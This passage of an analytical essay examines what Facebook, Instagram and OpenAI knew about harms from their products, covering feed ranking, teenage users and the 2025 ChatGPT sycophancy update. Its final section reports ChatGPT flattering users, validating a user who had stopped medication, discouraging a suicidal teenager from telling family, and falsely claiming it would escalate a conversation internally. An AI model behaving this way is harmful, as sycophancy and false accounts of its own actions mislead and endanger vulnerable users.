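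One experiment from 2020 did reduce usage. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) reports that Facebook asked users whether posts they had seen were good or bad for the world, and trained a model to find and demote the bad ones. The model worked, but people opened Facebook less often. An internal summary described the results as good "except that it led to a decrease in sessions". The team then demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. This left more objectionable posts in the feed but did not reduce sessions or time spent, and Facebook approved it. The article does not give the size of the original drop in sessions. Even so, Facebook had measured both the benefit of the stronger fix and the loss in usage when it chose the weaker one.

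A few days after the November election, as false claims of fraud spread widely, Zuckerberg agreed to give more weight to Facebook's private scores for the quality of news publishers. This made large outlets such as CNN and NPR more visible and partisan pages such as Breitbart and Occupy Democrats less visible. Some employees wanted to keep the "nicer news feed", but Guy Rosen, the executive responsible for cleaning up the platform, said there had never been a plan to make the changes permanent. The effect of the changes on usage is unknown.

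The news-quality boost was one of Facebook's "break glass" measures, emergency changes prepared for a contested election. In *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, a 2021 message to staff, Facebook defended removing most of them, calling them "blunt instruments". For example, limiting live videos that software predicted might be about the election had also suppressed ordinary ones. Facebook left some measures in place until February 2021, and it permanently stopped recommending civic, political and new groups. Its argument is persuasive for live video but weaker for the boost, which only gave more weight to scores the feed already used.

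### Political reasons for refusing a fix

Facebook also turned down fixes because of their political effects. *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020) describes a proposal called Sparing Sharing, intended to reduce the spread of posts favoured disproportionately by hyperactive users. These users were far more partisan than average, and some appeared on the site for up to 20 hours a day. Joel Kaplan, the head of policy, objected that the change would hurt publishers with enthusiastic followings. According to people briefed on the meeting, Zuckerberg approved it but cut its weighting by 80 per cent and asked staff not to bring him anything like it again.

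Staff on a related project, Common Ground, had warned in 2018 that some of their ideas for reducing polarisation were "antigrowth", so usage was also a consideration. But several people told Horwitz and Seetharaman that executives worried about changes that would affect conservatives more than others, at a time when Republicans were accusing Facebook of bias. In documents published by Gizmodo, employees also said this worry was why a feed update was shelved.

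Roose and colleagues heard the same explanation for limits on two other tools. One would have told people that they had interacted with false news. The other demoted posts that provoke many hateful comments, and Facebook applied it only to groups. Rosen disputed this account, saying that the first tool had worked less well than hoped and that the second could punish publishers for their followers' behaviour. Where politics or doubts about effectiveness drove these decisions, Facebook may have been wrong, but the decisions don't show that it chose usage over safety.

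### How Facebook answered

A Facebook spokesperson said in Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history* that MSI existed to encourage conversations between family and friends, and that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions. Facebook also told staff that polarisation in the US began rising decades before social media, and that polarisation had fallen in some other countries with high social media use. These are good arguments against blaming Facebook for polarisation as a whole, but not against the narrower finding that its ranking rewarded angry and misleading posts.

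Facebook spokesman Joe Osborne told Roose and colleagues that no change to the feed was "ever solely made because of its impact on time spent". Usage could still have been one reason among several, which is all the definition requires.

Facebook has also objected that the leaked documents were selective. They are incomplete, since they lack the figure for the loss in MSI, but they include evidence in the company's favour, such as a finding that posts shared by close friends were more trustworthy and more meaningful to users. Facebook holds the test results that could fill the gaps.

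### What outside experiments found

*A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) summarises several large experiments that Meta and a group of academics ran on US users around the 2020 election. One gave people a chronological feed for three months. On Facebook, they saw almost half as much uncivil content but over two-thirds more content from untrustworthy sources, and they spent much less time on the site. A second experiment hid all reshares, and another cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third. None of the three measurably changed polarisation.

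The reshare experiment also gives a rough idea of how much removing downstream MSI might have reduced time spent on Facebook. Its participants were heavy users, with the control group spending 73 per cent more time on Facebook than the average US user and the group without reshares spending 64 per cent more. Hiding every reshare therefore reduced time spent by about 5 per cent. Removing one term that favoured posts likely to be reshared would presumably have reduced it by less.

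Critics argue that the experiments compared their alternatives with an unusually clean feed. Courthouse News reports that Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst identified 63 break-glass changes that Meta introduced at the start of November 2020, during the study of chronological feeds. Facebook had already weakened downstream MSI for civic and health posts. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, called the studies rigorous but said Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence.

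Changing individual feeds also cannot undo how publishers have adapted to a ranking formula. If MSI did harm mainly by encouraging parties to attack one another, a person given a chronological feed would still see the attacks, because the parties would still be writing for everyone else's feed.

Later researchers used browser extensions to change feeds without the platforms' help. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes a ten-day study that reordered the X feeds of 1,256 Americans to show them fewer or more posts expressing hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. People who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers detected no significant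 change in time spent or in rates of liking and reposting. Participants completed the final survey the day after the experiment ended, so the study doesn't show whether the changes in feeling last.

In a longer test, reported in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit for six months around the 2024 US election. Together, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other by 1.5 degrees, but had no detectable effect on support for political violence. Time on Facebook fell by 22 seconds a day, while time on X rose by 19 seconds. People also reported slightly worse experiences, mainly under the rankings that added news or posts challenging political stereotypes. A ranking that promoted constructive posts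 and demoted toxic ones reduced polarisation without significantly worsening people's experiences. The browser extension that re-ranked the feeds worked only on desktop computers, so a platform that also changed its mobile feeds might see larger effects.

*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) found in a controlled experiment that popularity-based rankings that reward engagement and personalisation made audiences more polarised and led them to consume more extreme content. The mechanism that Facebook's staff described is therefore plausible, but the field experiments suggest that it has little effect on any one person's feelings about the other party. Facebook is probably right that its 2018 change explains little of America's political division.

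Staff measured the spread of false, toxic and violent posts more directly than any other harm, and a null result on polarisation does not refute that harm. The field experiments also took place in the United States, so they cannot show what the same ranking did in Ethiopia or Myanmar, where Facebook had thought the danger serious enough to change the ranking.

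## What did Meta know about teenagers on Instagram?

*Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show* (Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2021) reports that about 22 million American teenagers opened Instagram each day in 2021, compared with five million for Facebook. Meta therefore relied on Instagram to win young users, and its staff spent years studying how the app affected them. Haugen's leak revealed some of that research, and lawsuits have revealed more. The most reliable account is in the findings that Judge Bryan Biedscheid of New Mexico's First Judicial District Court issued on 6 August 2026. Meta had evidence of compulsive use and of adults preying on children. The findings contain less about what each fix would have cost, and the best evidence on that comes from leaked documents and allegations in other lawsuits.

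### What teenagers told Instagram's researchers

Between 2019 and 2021, Instagram's researchers ran focus groups, diary studies and surveys on teenagers' mental health. One of their slides, which became famous, read "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." The figure covered only girls who already had such issues. In a March 2020 presentation, the researchers reported more carefully that 32 per cent of teenage girls said Instagram made them feel worse when they felt bad about their bodies. If, hypothetically, half of all teenage girls felt bad about their bodies, Instagram would have made about one in six of all teenage girls feel worse, by their own account.

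Among teenagers who reported suicidal thoughts, 13 per cent of British users and 6 per cent of American users traced the desire to kill themselves to Instagram. The researchers also found that most teenagers could manage the effects of comparing themselves with others, and that the fun of using the app could outweigh those effects.

Teenagers can report how they feel, but they can't know how they would have felt without Instagram. Two Meta researchers told Wells and colleagues that some samples were small and that the cause of some findings was unclear. But Meta's staff had concluded that social comparison was worse on Instagram than on TikTok or Snapchat because Instagram focuses on bodies and lifestyle, which gave the company a reason to examine Instagram's design.

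In public the company was more reassuring. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told reporters in May 2021 that the app's effect on teenagers' well-being was probably "quite small". When two senators asked for the internal research that August, Facebook replied with a six-page letter that included none of its studies.

*Case Study on Online Youth Harms*, a Harvard working paper based on Haugen's documents, counts 70 distinct recommendations from staff, including giving "fun" photo filters more prominence than ones that beautify faces. The paper also cites a CNN report that Zuckerberg rejected a 2019 proposal to disable beauty filters, although Mosseri and other executives supported it. It doesn't estimate how disabling the filters would have affected usage, so it cannot show whether that was why he rejected the proposal.

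### Compulsive use

In 2018, staff described autoplay, endless scroll, low-value notifications and updates to counts as "addictive-like". In August 2022, they reported that 18.3 per cent of Instagram's weekly teenage users showed behaviours associated with problematic use, and that 7.4 per cent used it late at night, when they were probably losing sleep as a result. The judge's findings do not include the criteria that staff used. Showing these behaviours does not amount to addiction, but nearly one in five teenage users is too many to dismiss as unusual cases.

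Reducing notifications was an obvious fix, and staff knew it would reduce usage. In a May 2020 presentation, they drew an arrow from "Fewer Notifications" to "Fewer Sessions" and another from there to "Less Time Spent". The same presentation described the teenage brain as about 80 per cent mature, with judgement and planning still developing. Meta therefore knew that notifications brought teenagers back and that teenagers were poorly equipped to resist them. It is unknown how much usage Meta expected to lose.

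Meta proposed limits on notifications at the New Mexico trial. The judge found its proposals compelling and ordered the company to stop push notifications to under-18s between 10 pm and 7 am, and during school hours in term time. The order exempts urgent alerts and messages from people the teenagers are connected to. Instagram can evidently work without late-night notifications, so Meta could have made this change earlier.

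Autoplay and endless scroll are a harder case. Other platforms use them too, and the judge declined to make Meta remove them, partly because that might put it at a disadvantage to competitors. In 2024, half of American teenagers used Instagram daily, while 57 per cent used TikTok daily and 73 per cent used YouTube daily. If Instagram had become less absorbing, some teenagers would probably have scrolled on other platforms instead. Meta could have tested how much their total screen time would fall, at least with volunteers who agreed to share that data.

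By 2021 Meta was testing a mitigation, prompts that asked users whether they wanted a break. That August, according to the Harvard working paper, Zuckerberg turned down a request for more investment in work on addiction, self-harm and bullying because staffing was "too constrained". In June 2023, five years after the first report, staff noted that the ranking of teenagers' feeds was "especially driven by engagement terms", meaning that Meta still chose what teenagers saw largely by what would keep them engaged.

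The 2022 figures are much better evidence than an employee chat quoted by school districts suing Meta. *Plaintiffs’ Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025) cites the chat, in which one employee calls Instagram a drug and another replies, "We're basically pushers." The employee who made the first remark later testified that the comments were sarcastic, according to Briefly's *Meta allegedly buried internal research on social media harms*.

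### Recommending children to adults

In June 2019, Meta's staff tested which accounts Instagram recommended to "groomers", adults who befriend children to abuse them, and found that 26 per cent belonged to teenagers. People who followed minors' accounts would also see photos of teenagers on the Explore page, where Instagram suggests posts from strangers. In October 2020, an employee wrote in an internal chat that People You May Know, a feature that suggests connections, was responsible for 80 per cent of the connections between adults and minors that broke Meta's rules.

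Nobody designed Instagram to help groomers, but Arturo Bejar, a former Meta engineering director, testified that "the product is very good at connecting people with interests", whatever the interest. The judgment gives no figure for how often Instagram recommended teenagers to ordinary adults, so we cannot tell from the 26 per cent figure how strongly the software favoured groomers' interests. Meta could see the danger without that comparison. The 80 per cent figure comes from one employee's statement in a chat, but if it is even roughly right, changing a single feature would have prevented most of the violating connections.

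The narrowest fix was to stop recommending teenagers to adults they didn't know, which the judge has now ordered. The judgment doesn't include an estimate of what Meta would lose by doing this, but the school districts' filing includes one for a broader fix, making teenagers' accounts private by default. According to the Western Journal, the districts allege that in 2020 Meta expected this change to lose 1.5 million monthly teenage users a year and prevent 5.4 million unwanted interactions a day. An employee reportedly warned of "a potentially untenable problem with engagement and growth".

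If those estimates were right, Meta would have prevented about 1,300 unwanted interactions in the first year for each teenage user it lost. Many would have been trivial, such as a stranger's follow request, but some would have come from groomers. Researchers had recommended the change around 2019, according to HK Pinoy TV's account of the filing, and a 2022 audit found that Instagram had recommended 1.4 million potentially inappropriate adults to teenagers. Instagram made all teenagers' accounts private about five years after the 2020 estimate.

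Fortune (2024) reports that New Mexico's lawyers also alleged that Instagram lacked safeguards for children that Facebook already had. If that is true, technical difficulty is a poor excuse for Instagram's delay in adding them. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said that the school districts' filing relied on "cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions" and that the company's safety measures were effective.

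If the alleged estimates are genuine, this is the strongest evidence that Meta knowingly kept a harmful behaviour on Instagram, because staff had found the harm, a fix was available, and someone had predicted how many users Meta would lose by making it. The court's findings confirm the harm but not Meta's reason for delaying the fix.

### Project Daisy

Teenagers told Instagram's researchers that like counts made them anxious. In Project Daisy, announced in November 2019, Meta tested hiding like counts on other people's posts while letting users see the counts on their own. One participant welcomed the change because "I'll be the only one that will notice if it flopped". Staff wanted to relieve the pressure to collect likes, but also to signal that Meta "cares about wellbeing".

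The Harvard working paper reproduces the results. Each figure below is the change from the control group, with its margin of error in brackets. If a change is smaller than its margin, chance could easily explain it.

| Measure on Instagram | All users | Teenagers |
|---|---|---|
| Daily users | −0.09% (±0.07) | +0.02% (±0.16) |
| Sessions | −0.28% (±0.21) | −0.34% (±0.40) |
| Time spent | −0.29% (±0.24) | −0.19% (±0.49) |
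| Likes | −1.16% (±0.32) | −1.04% (±0.40) |
| Comments | −2.13% (±0.70) | −2.67% (±1.03) |

Instagram's revenue fell by 1.0 per cent, give or take 0.9 points, and clicks on advertisements fell by 0.9 per cent. Teenagers liked and commented less, but the test detected no drop in the time they spent on the app or the number who used it each day.

Staff also surveyed about 2,700 younger users in each group. After seven weeks, those with hidden counts compared their likes with other people's less often, which was Daisy's aim, scoring 2.44 against 2.64 in the control group. They also cared slightly less about how many likes they got. But the two groups gave almost identical average ratings of how good they had felt while looking at their feeds, at 3.51 and 3.52. Hiding counts may have been too small a change to make teenagers feel better overall, since they could still see the photos they were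 comparing themselves with.

The research team tentatively recommended launching Daisy on Instagram in March 2020, citing enthusiasm among policymakers, the press and academics, but called the case for it "a judgment call". Meta didn't launch it that month. In a later document, staff considered two options: launching with adjustments and more research, or blocking the launch because Daisy missed commercial targets, including revenue. Zuckerberg saw a slide in 2020 stating that overall well-being had not changed. Wells and colleagues report that senior executives nevertheless argued for a launch because the press and parents would see it as a sign that Instagram cared about its users.

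In May 2021 Meta released Daisy, which hid like counts, as an opt-in setting. Instagram said some people benefited from not seeing the counts, while others were annoyed because they used them to judge what was popular. In the survey, users with hidden counts did find popular posts harder to identify.

*Case Study on Online Youth Harms* treats Daisy as an example of commercial interests winning over safety. Revenue clearly counted against the launch, but Meta also had a fair reason to doubt that Daisy would do much good. Its choice of default is harder to defend, because it could have hidden like counts by default only for teenagers, who had shown a small benefit and no measurable drop in time spent on the app. The New Mexico judge has ordered Meta to do this for under-18s, who now need a parent's permission to turn the counts back on.

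The working paper also criticises the team's recommendation to drop the Facebook version, arguing that teenagers there had responded much as they had on Instagram, but its own tables offer little support for this. In Meta's Australia-only Facebook test, younger users compared likes equally often with and without the change. Those who had it were less inclined to think that hiding counts would make Facebook better for them (2.94 against 3.20).

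### The study Meta stopped

In a 2020 study code-named Project Mercury, Meta and the survey firm Nielsen examined the effects of giving up Facebook for a week. In internal documents quoted by the school districts, staff reported that people who did so felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, and compared themselves with others less. The study offers only indirect evidence about Instagram. *Meta shut down internal research into mental health effects of Facebook, Instagram* (2025), a Reuters report in The Jakarta Post, describes the research as covering both apps, but the quoted result mentions only Facebook, as does a later version of the report, Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025).

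According to the filing, Meta stopped further work and internally blamed the results on the "existing media narrative" about the company. Staff privately assured Nick Clegg, then head of global public policy, that the findings were valid. One employee feared that keeping quiet would be like tobacco companies hiding what they knew about cigarettes. Stone said Meta stopped the study because its methodology was flawed.

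Meta's objection has some merit, because people who give up Facebook know they have, and if they have read that it is bad for them, they may expect to feel better and report that they do. But Meta could have foreseen this problem before commissioning the study, and could have addressed it with further research, for example by measuring sleep as well as mood. The filing alleges that Meta later told Congress it had no ability to quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. A franker answer would have mentioned the study and its weaknesses.

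Meta did take part in a much larger experiment, and its results are public. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, researchers paid some adults to leave one of the two apps for the six weeks before the 2020 US election, and others to leave for only the first of those weeks. Reason (2025) reports that 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users took part, and that eight of the 27 authors worked for Meta. On an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, people who stayed off Facebook for all six weeks improved by 0.060 standard deviations relative to those who left for one week. For Instagram, the improvement was 0.041. Either improvement would move a person from the median to about the 52nd percentile.

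The benefit of leaving Instagram came mainly from women under 25, though the researchers described that analysis as exploratory. This finding matches what teenage girls had told Instagram's own researchers. The small average effect makes it less likely that Project Mercury had found a large harm to the typical user.

### The dispute over cause

Ward, the state's expert in the New Mexico trial, estimated that 21 per cent of children with a mental health concern would not have had one without social media. He also estimated that social media accounts for a concern in one child in ten. Together, these estimates imply that about 48 of every 100 children had a concern. The share he attributed to social media was 26 per cent for symptoms of depression, 15 per cent for sleeping less than eight hours, and 40 per cent for disordered eating among middle school pupils.

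Meta's witness Justin McCrary criticised Ward's analysis, but the judge found McCrary's own presentation of the data incomplete. Three more of Meta's experts, Laurence Steinberg, Randy Auerbach and Michael Baiocchi, argued that the research does not prove causation.

The judge preferred the state's experts because they considered several kinds of evidence together. Jean Twenge, a psychologist, testified that most studies following adolescents over time find that social media use leads to depression, and that people who cut down on it in experiments become less lonely and depressed. Kimothi Cain, a child psychiatrist in New Mexico, testified that social media played a significant role in the conditions of about 30 per cent of the children her clinic treated. The judge also noted that Steinberg, Auerbach and Baiocchi do not regularly treat patients. That criticism is weak, because the judge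 accepted figures from Ward, who is a decision scientist.

New Mexico law required only that Meta's platforms be a significant contributing cause, even if poverty, violence and other companies also contributed. The judge's conclusion that harm was highly probable also did not depend on Ward's percentages. The ruling can therefore be right about Meta's responsibility even if 21 per cent is too high.

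There is some reason to think Ward's estimate is too high. If symptoms follow a bell curve, removing the concerns of 10 in every 48 affected children would require an average improvement of about a quarter of a standard deviation, roughly six times the effect of leaving Instagram in the 2020 experiment. Some of the gap is expected, because Ward was estimating the effect of all social media on children, while the experiment removed one app from adults for a few weeks and left them free to use others. Some of the rest may be due to unhappiness that came before the social media use and that Ward's survey data did not capture.

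Reviewers disagree too. In After Babel's *Mountains of Evidence*, Jonathan Haidt and Zach Rausch summarise their review for the *World Happiness Report 2026*. They conclude from seven lines of evidence that social media substantially raises the risk of anxiety and depression, and that using it less improves mental health. The review is independent of Meta but not neutral, because Haidt has long campaigned on the issue. The Harvard working paper, by contrast, cites research from Oxford, Stanford and elsewhere that found little evidence of a link.

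Some of the disagreement is about method. The psychologist Christopher Ferguson combined the results of experiments in which people reduced their social media use, and was sceptical that they showed an effect. After Babel's *The Fundamental Flaws of The Only Meta-Analysis of Social Media Reduction Experiments* objects that he averaged different measures of well-being without explaining which ones he chose. Loneliness, passing moods and clinical depression may respond differently, so an average can hide a change in one of them.

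Instagram's share of the harm is even less certain. New Mexico school leaders testified that Instagram causes more of the problems they see than any other platform, and the judge thought this was partly because it emphasizes personal relationships. But the state's representative acknowledged that criminals who commit sextortion, threatening to publish a victim's nude images, mainly use Snapchat. Meta could reduce this uncertainty by randomly varying which Instagram features teenagers get and tracking their sleep and mood for more than seven weeks.

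### Meta's protections for teenagers

Meta has added many protections. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) traces them from comment filters in 2016 to limits on who can start private chats with teenagers, and reports that most address harassment and offensive content. In January 2024, Meta also announced that it would hide posts about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders from teenagers. It has done less to address compulsive use.

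Meta now automatically places teenagers in Teen Accounts, which limit who can contact them and what they see. Under-16s need a parent's permission to loosen the settings. Meta says 97 per cent of 13- to 15-year-olds have stayed within the restrictions on Instagram. That figure is a poor measure of whether teenagers like the restrictions, because they need permission to loosen them, but it does show how many teenagers a default can reach, whereas Daisy reached only people who looked for it.

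The restrictions also depend on Meta knowing which users are teenagers. The judge called age verification the key to making Meta's platforms safe, but found that it is much harder for children around 13, who rarely have identity documents. Federal privacy law limits the data Meta can collect from younger children to estimate their ages.

New Mexico's First Judicial District Court found that Meta significantly improved its protections during the lawsuit, and ordered it not to weaken them for five years without the state's agreement or the court's permission. The court also found that the platforms are valuable because they help people keep in touch with friends and family, give members of marginalised groups a community they may lack offline, and bring customers to small businesses. The judge therefore looked for remedies that would reduce the harm while keeping the platforms viable, and refused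 the state's requests to change Meta's algorithms. Teenagers in the state will get fewer notifications and no visible like counts by default, but Instagram can still select the posts they see by predicting what will keep them engaged.

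## What did OpenAI know about ChatGPT's sycophancy, and when did it act?

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that had done well in tests but that some of its own experts distrusted. On 28 April, after users had found the update sycophantic, OpenAI began restoring a version from March that its chief executive, Sam Altman, also considered sycophantic. The two decisions deserve separate judgements because OpenAI had only weak evidence of a problem when it released the April update, but knew a good deal more when it made the March version the default again.

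Most of what is public comes from two posts that OpenAI published that spring and from a New York Times article, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). The reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and some anonymously. The Times is suing OpenAI over copyright (Platformer, *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis*), so it is not a neutral party, but its account of the April update matches OpenAI's on most points.

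### Early warnings

OpenAI's staff were arguing about emotional dependence on chatbots in 2020, two years before it released ChatGPT. An app called Replika was using OpenAI's language model to let people create AI friends, and many users fell in love with theirs. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote on forums that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal feelings. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how the model handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Krueger and some colleagues thought it was risky to let Replika use the model. Others argued that adults should be free to do what they wanted. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its tools for adult content.

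Krueger told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". That fairly describes the general danger. The Replika episode showed that distressed people would confide in a language model and that the model could answer them badly. But Replika was designed for companionship and ChatGPT was not, so OpenAI couldn't infer from the episode how often ChatGPT's users would become dependent.

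OpenAI also knew about sycophancy in particular. A researcher had described the risk of "sycophant models" in 2021, and OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, included the instruction "don't be sycophantic". Yet OpenAI had no test for whether a new version followed that instruction. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed one in 2022, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists two sets of test questions that anyone can download. OpenAI could have had a basic test long before April 2025.

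### The studies with MIT

In May 2024 OpenAI demonstrated a voice mode so flirtatious that staff cut the sound during the livestream. Outside testers with early access thanked the chatbot more often than usual, and some told it "I'll miss you" when the testing ended. This led OpenAI to work with the MIT Media Lab on its first research into how ChatGPT affected people's emotional well-being.

OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* describes two studies from that autumn. In one, OpenAI used software to look for signs of emotional engagement in nearly 40 million interactions and surveyed more than 4,000 users about how they felt towards ChatGPT. In the other, MIT recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers varied whether people typed or spoke, how engaging the voice was and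 what kind of conversation they had.

Emotional conversations were rare, and a small group of heavy users accounted for many of them. A more engaging voice did not lead to worse outcomes. On average, the people who used ChatGPT the most were lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable.

The studies can't show that heavy use caused any of this. The researchers randomly assigned participants to versions of ChatGPT, but participants chose how long to use it beyond the five minutes, and lonely people may have chosen to use it for longer. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the researchers couldn't compare them with non-users. Jason Phang, one of the OpenAI researchers, told Platformer that the results were "correlations from a preliminary study". The participants were all adults in the United States, and the trial took place before the 2025 updates that made ChatGPT more sycophantic.

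A less noticed result is that personal conversations were associated with more loneliness but, at moderate levels of use, with less emotional dependence. Conversations about impersonal subjects tended to increase dependence, especially among heavy users. A company that looked for dependence only in personal conversations would therefore miss some of it.

The researchers suggested that ChatGPT should encourage people to take a break during very long sessions. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the researchers weren't sure how hard to press the product team, and three employees said that some colleagues considered the study too small and poorly designed. OpenAI took up the idea only months later, after reports of severe effects on some users. Although the colleagues' doubts were a good reason not to announce that ChatGPT made people lonely, they were a poor reason to shelve a reminder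 that OpenAI could have tried on a small share of users.

OpenAI published the findings in March 2025. Platformer's columnist credited it for doing so and contrasted it with Meta, which had done far less research of this kind since Haugen's leak.

In the same month, Altman and other executives received a wave of strange emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked a few lieutenants to look into it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said the emails put the new behaviour "on our radar". OpenAI could not tell how common such conversations were, because its investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child abuse material, not psychological distress. The MIT collaboration had just shown that its software could search tens of millions of interactions for emotional content.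 The same kind of system could have searched for delusions with a different classifier. OpenAI does badly here on Diamantis's test of how easily a company could have put its scattered information together.

### How HH reached the public

For the April update, engineers trained many versions of GPT-4o in slightly different ways, and OpenAI ran A/B tests on the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. Users preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH, and four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users were also more likely to return to it each day. This return rate had become an important measure at OpenAI under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, who was overseeing the update. Turley recalled that when OpenAI first hired a company to track usage in early 2023, some researchers couldn't see why tracking usage mattered.

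HH then went to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, for what OpenAI calls a "vibe check". One member said the team thought HH felt off because it tried too hard to prolong conversations and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

OpenAI gives a milder version. It wrote in May that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. The two accounts may describe the same conversations, since a complaint about gushing language could count as either. But if the testers had named the fault and were discussing it on a dedicated channel, OpenAI overruled a correct diagnosis, whereas if they only disliked the tone, it overlooked a vague hint. OpenAI's wording favours the company on this point, so it deserves less trust than the damaging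 admissions in the same post. Most of the employees who gave the other account were anonymous, which weakens it.

Even on the employees' account, nobody had measured any harm from HH before the launch. Experts had raised a concern, but HH had good scores and satisfied users. It was careless to release HH to hundreds of millions of people without testing that concern, but it would be an overstatement to say that OpenAI knew HH would hurt people. It is also unclear who made the decision. Georgetown Law's brief, published three months later by four former government technologists, listed the approval process among the questions that OpenAI had not yet answered.

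Users noticed the problem almost immediately. When one asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". Georgetown Law's brief cites a more worrying exchange, in which a user said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH.

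### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI said in its first post on the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a longer post on 2 May, it said the update had combined several changes, including a new signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

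At the time, two OpenAI employees emphasized different causes. Aidan McLaughlin, who designed models, wrote that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. Joanne Jang, who led Model Behavior, said the company had not accounted for user feedback with enough "nuance". OpenAI still rolled back the whole update after editing the system message, which suggests that the message was at most part of the problem.

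OpenAI's account may well be right about HH. But if the rating signal was new in HH, it cannot explain why earlier updates had also become sycophantic, and neither post addresses this.

OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, let users choose between personalities, recruit volunteers to try some versions early and add sycophancy tests to its release process. Its most important promise was to block releases over behaviour problems based on indirect measurements or expert judgement, even when A/B tests looked good.

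Long-term satisfaction is a better target than an immediate thumbs-up, but a person who depends on a chatbot may be satisfied with it for years. OpenAI's promise to block launches was stronger because it gave someone the authority to block a model even if users liked it.

### The decision to keep GG

When OpenAI withdrew HH, it returned to a version from late March known as GG, which once again became the version that most people used. Altman had written on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of those updates. They also report that OpenAI did not go back further because GG was better than its predecessors at mathematics, science and coding, and OpenAI didn't want to lose those gains.

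This decision is harder to excuse than the launch of HH. By 2 May OpenAI had publicly recognised that sycophancy could raise safety concerns, including about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour. It also had the March emails and the findings about heavy users. GG had been in use for a month, so OpenAI could not claim to be surprised by it.

Some things count in OpenAI's favour. It had not measured how sycophantic GG was, and GG may have been much milder than HH. The gains OpenAI wanted to keep did help people who used ChatGPT for work or study. OpenAI also said it was changing its training and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy, although it has not published how much GG improved as a result.

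OpenAI's restoration of GG meets most of the conditions for knowingly shipping a harmful behaviour. Nobody wanted GG to be sycophantic, OpenAI had evidence of the danger, and an older version was available. The condition it doesn't meet is a commercial motive. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give capability as the reason OpenAI did not go back further. Better coding attracts customers, but they do not report that anyone estimated how much usage or revenue OpenAI would lose with an older version. OpenAI could also have compromised, for example by keeping GG for coding and giving everyone else an older version until it had a sycophancy test.

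OpenAI told users little about any of this. In its first post, it described the restored version as having "more balanced behavior". This was true compared with HH, but the post gave no indication that Altman considered the restored version sycophantic too. In its brief, Georgetown Law asked how OpenAI had told people that they had been receiving the kind of answers that raised safety concerns.

At least one serious case began after GG's return. In May 2025 ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, that he had discovered a mathematical formula that could break the internet. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, analysed more than a million words of the conversation and found that the company's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks (*Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, 2025). When Brooks realised what had happened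 and asked ChatGPT to report the incident to OpenAI, it claimed that it would "escalate this conversation internally", which it had no means of doing.

Adler's result shows that OpenAI had tools that could spot a conversation like this one, but not that anyone at OpenAI saw the flags. OpenAI replied in Fortune (2025) that it had been directing users to professional help, strengthening safeguards on sensitive topics and encouraging breaks in long sessions, with advice from mental health experts.

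The New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalised and three died. This count cannot show how many would have had a crisis anyway, or which version each person was using. One of the dead was Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who began discussing suicide with ChatGPT in March 2025 and killed himself in April. ChatGPT sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family. After Raine's parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations, but it denied responsibility for his death and said ChatGPT had encouraged him to seek help. Fortune (2025) reports that seven further lawsuits allege OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic.

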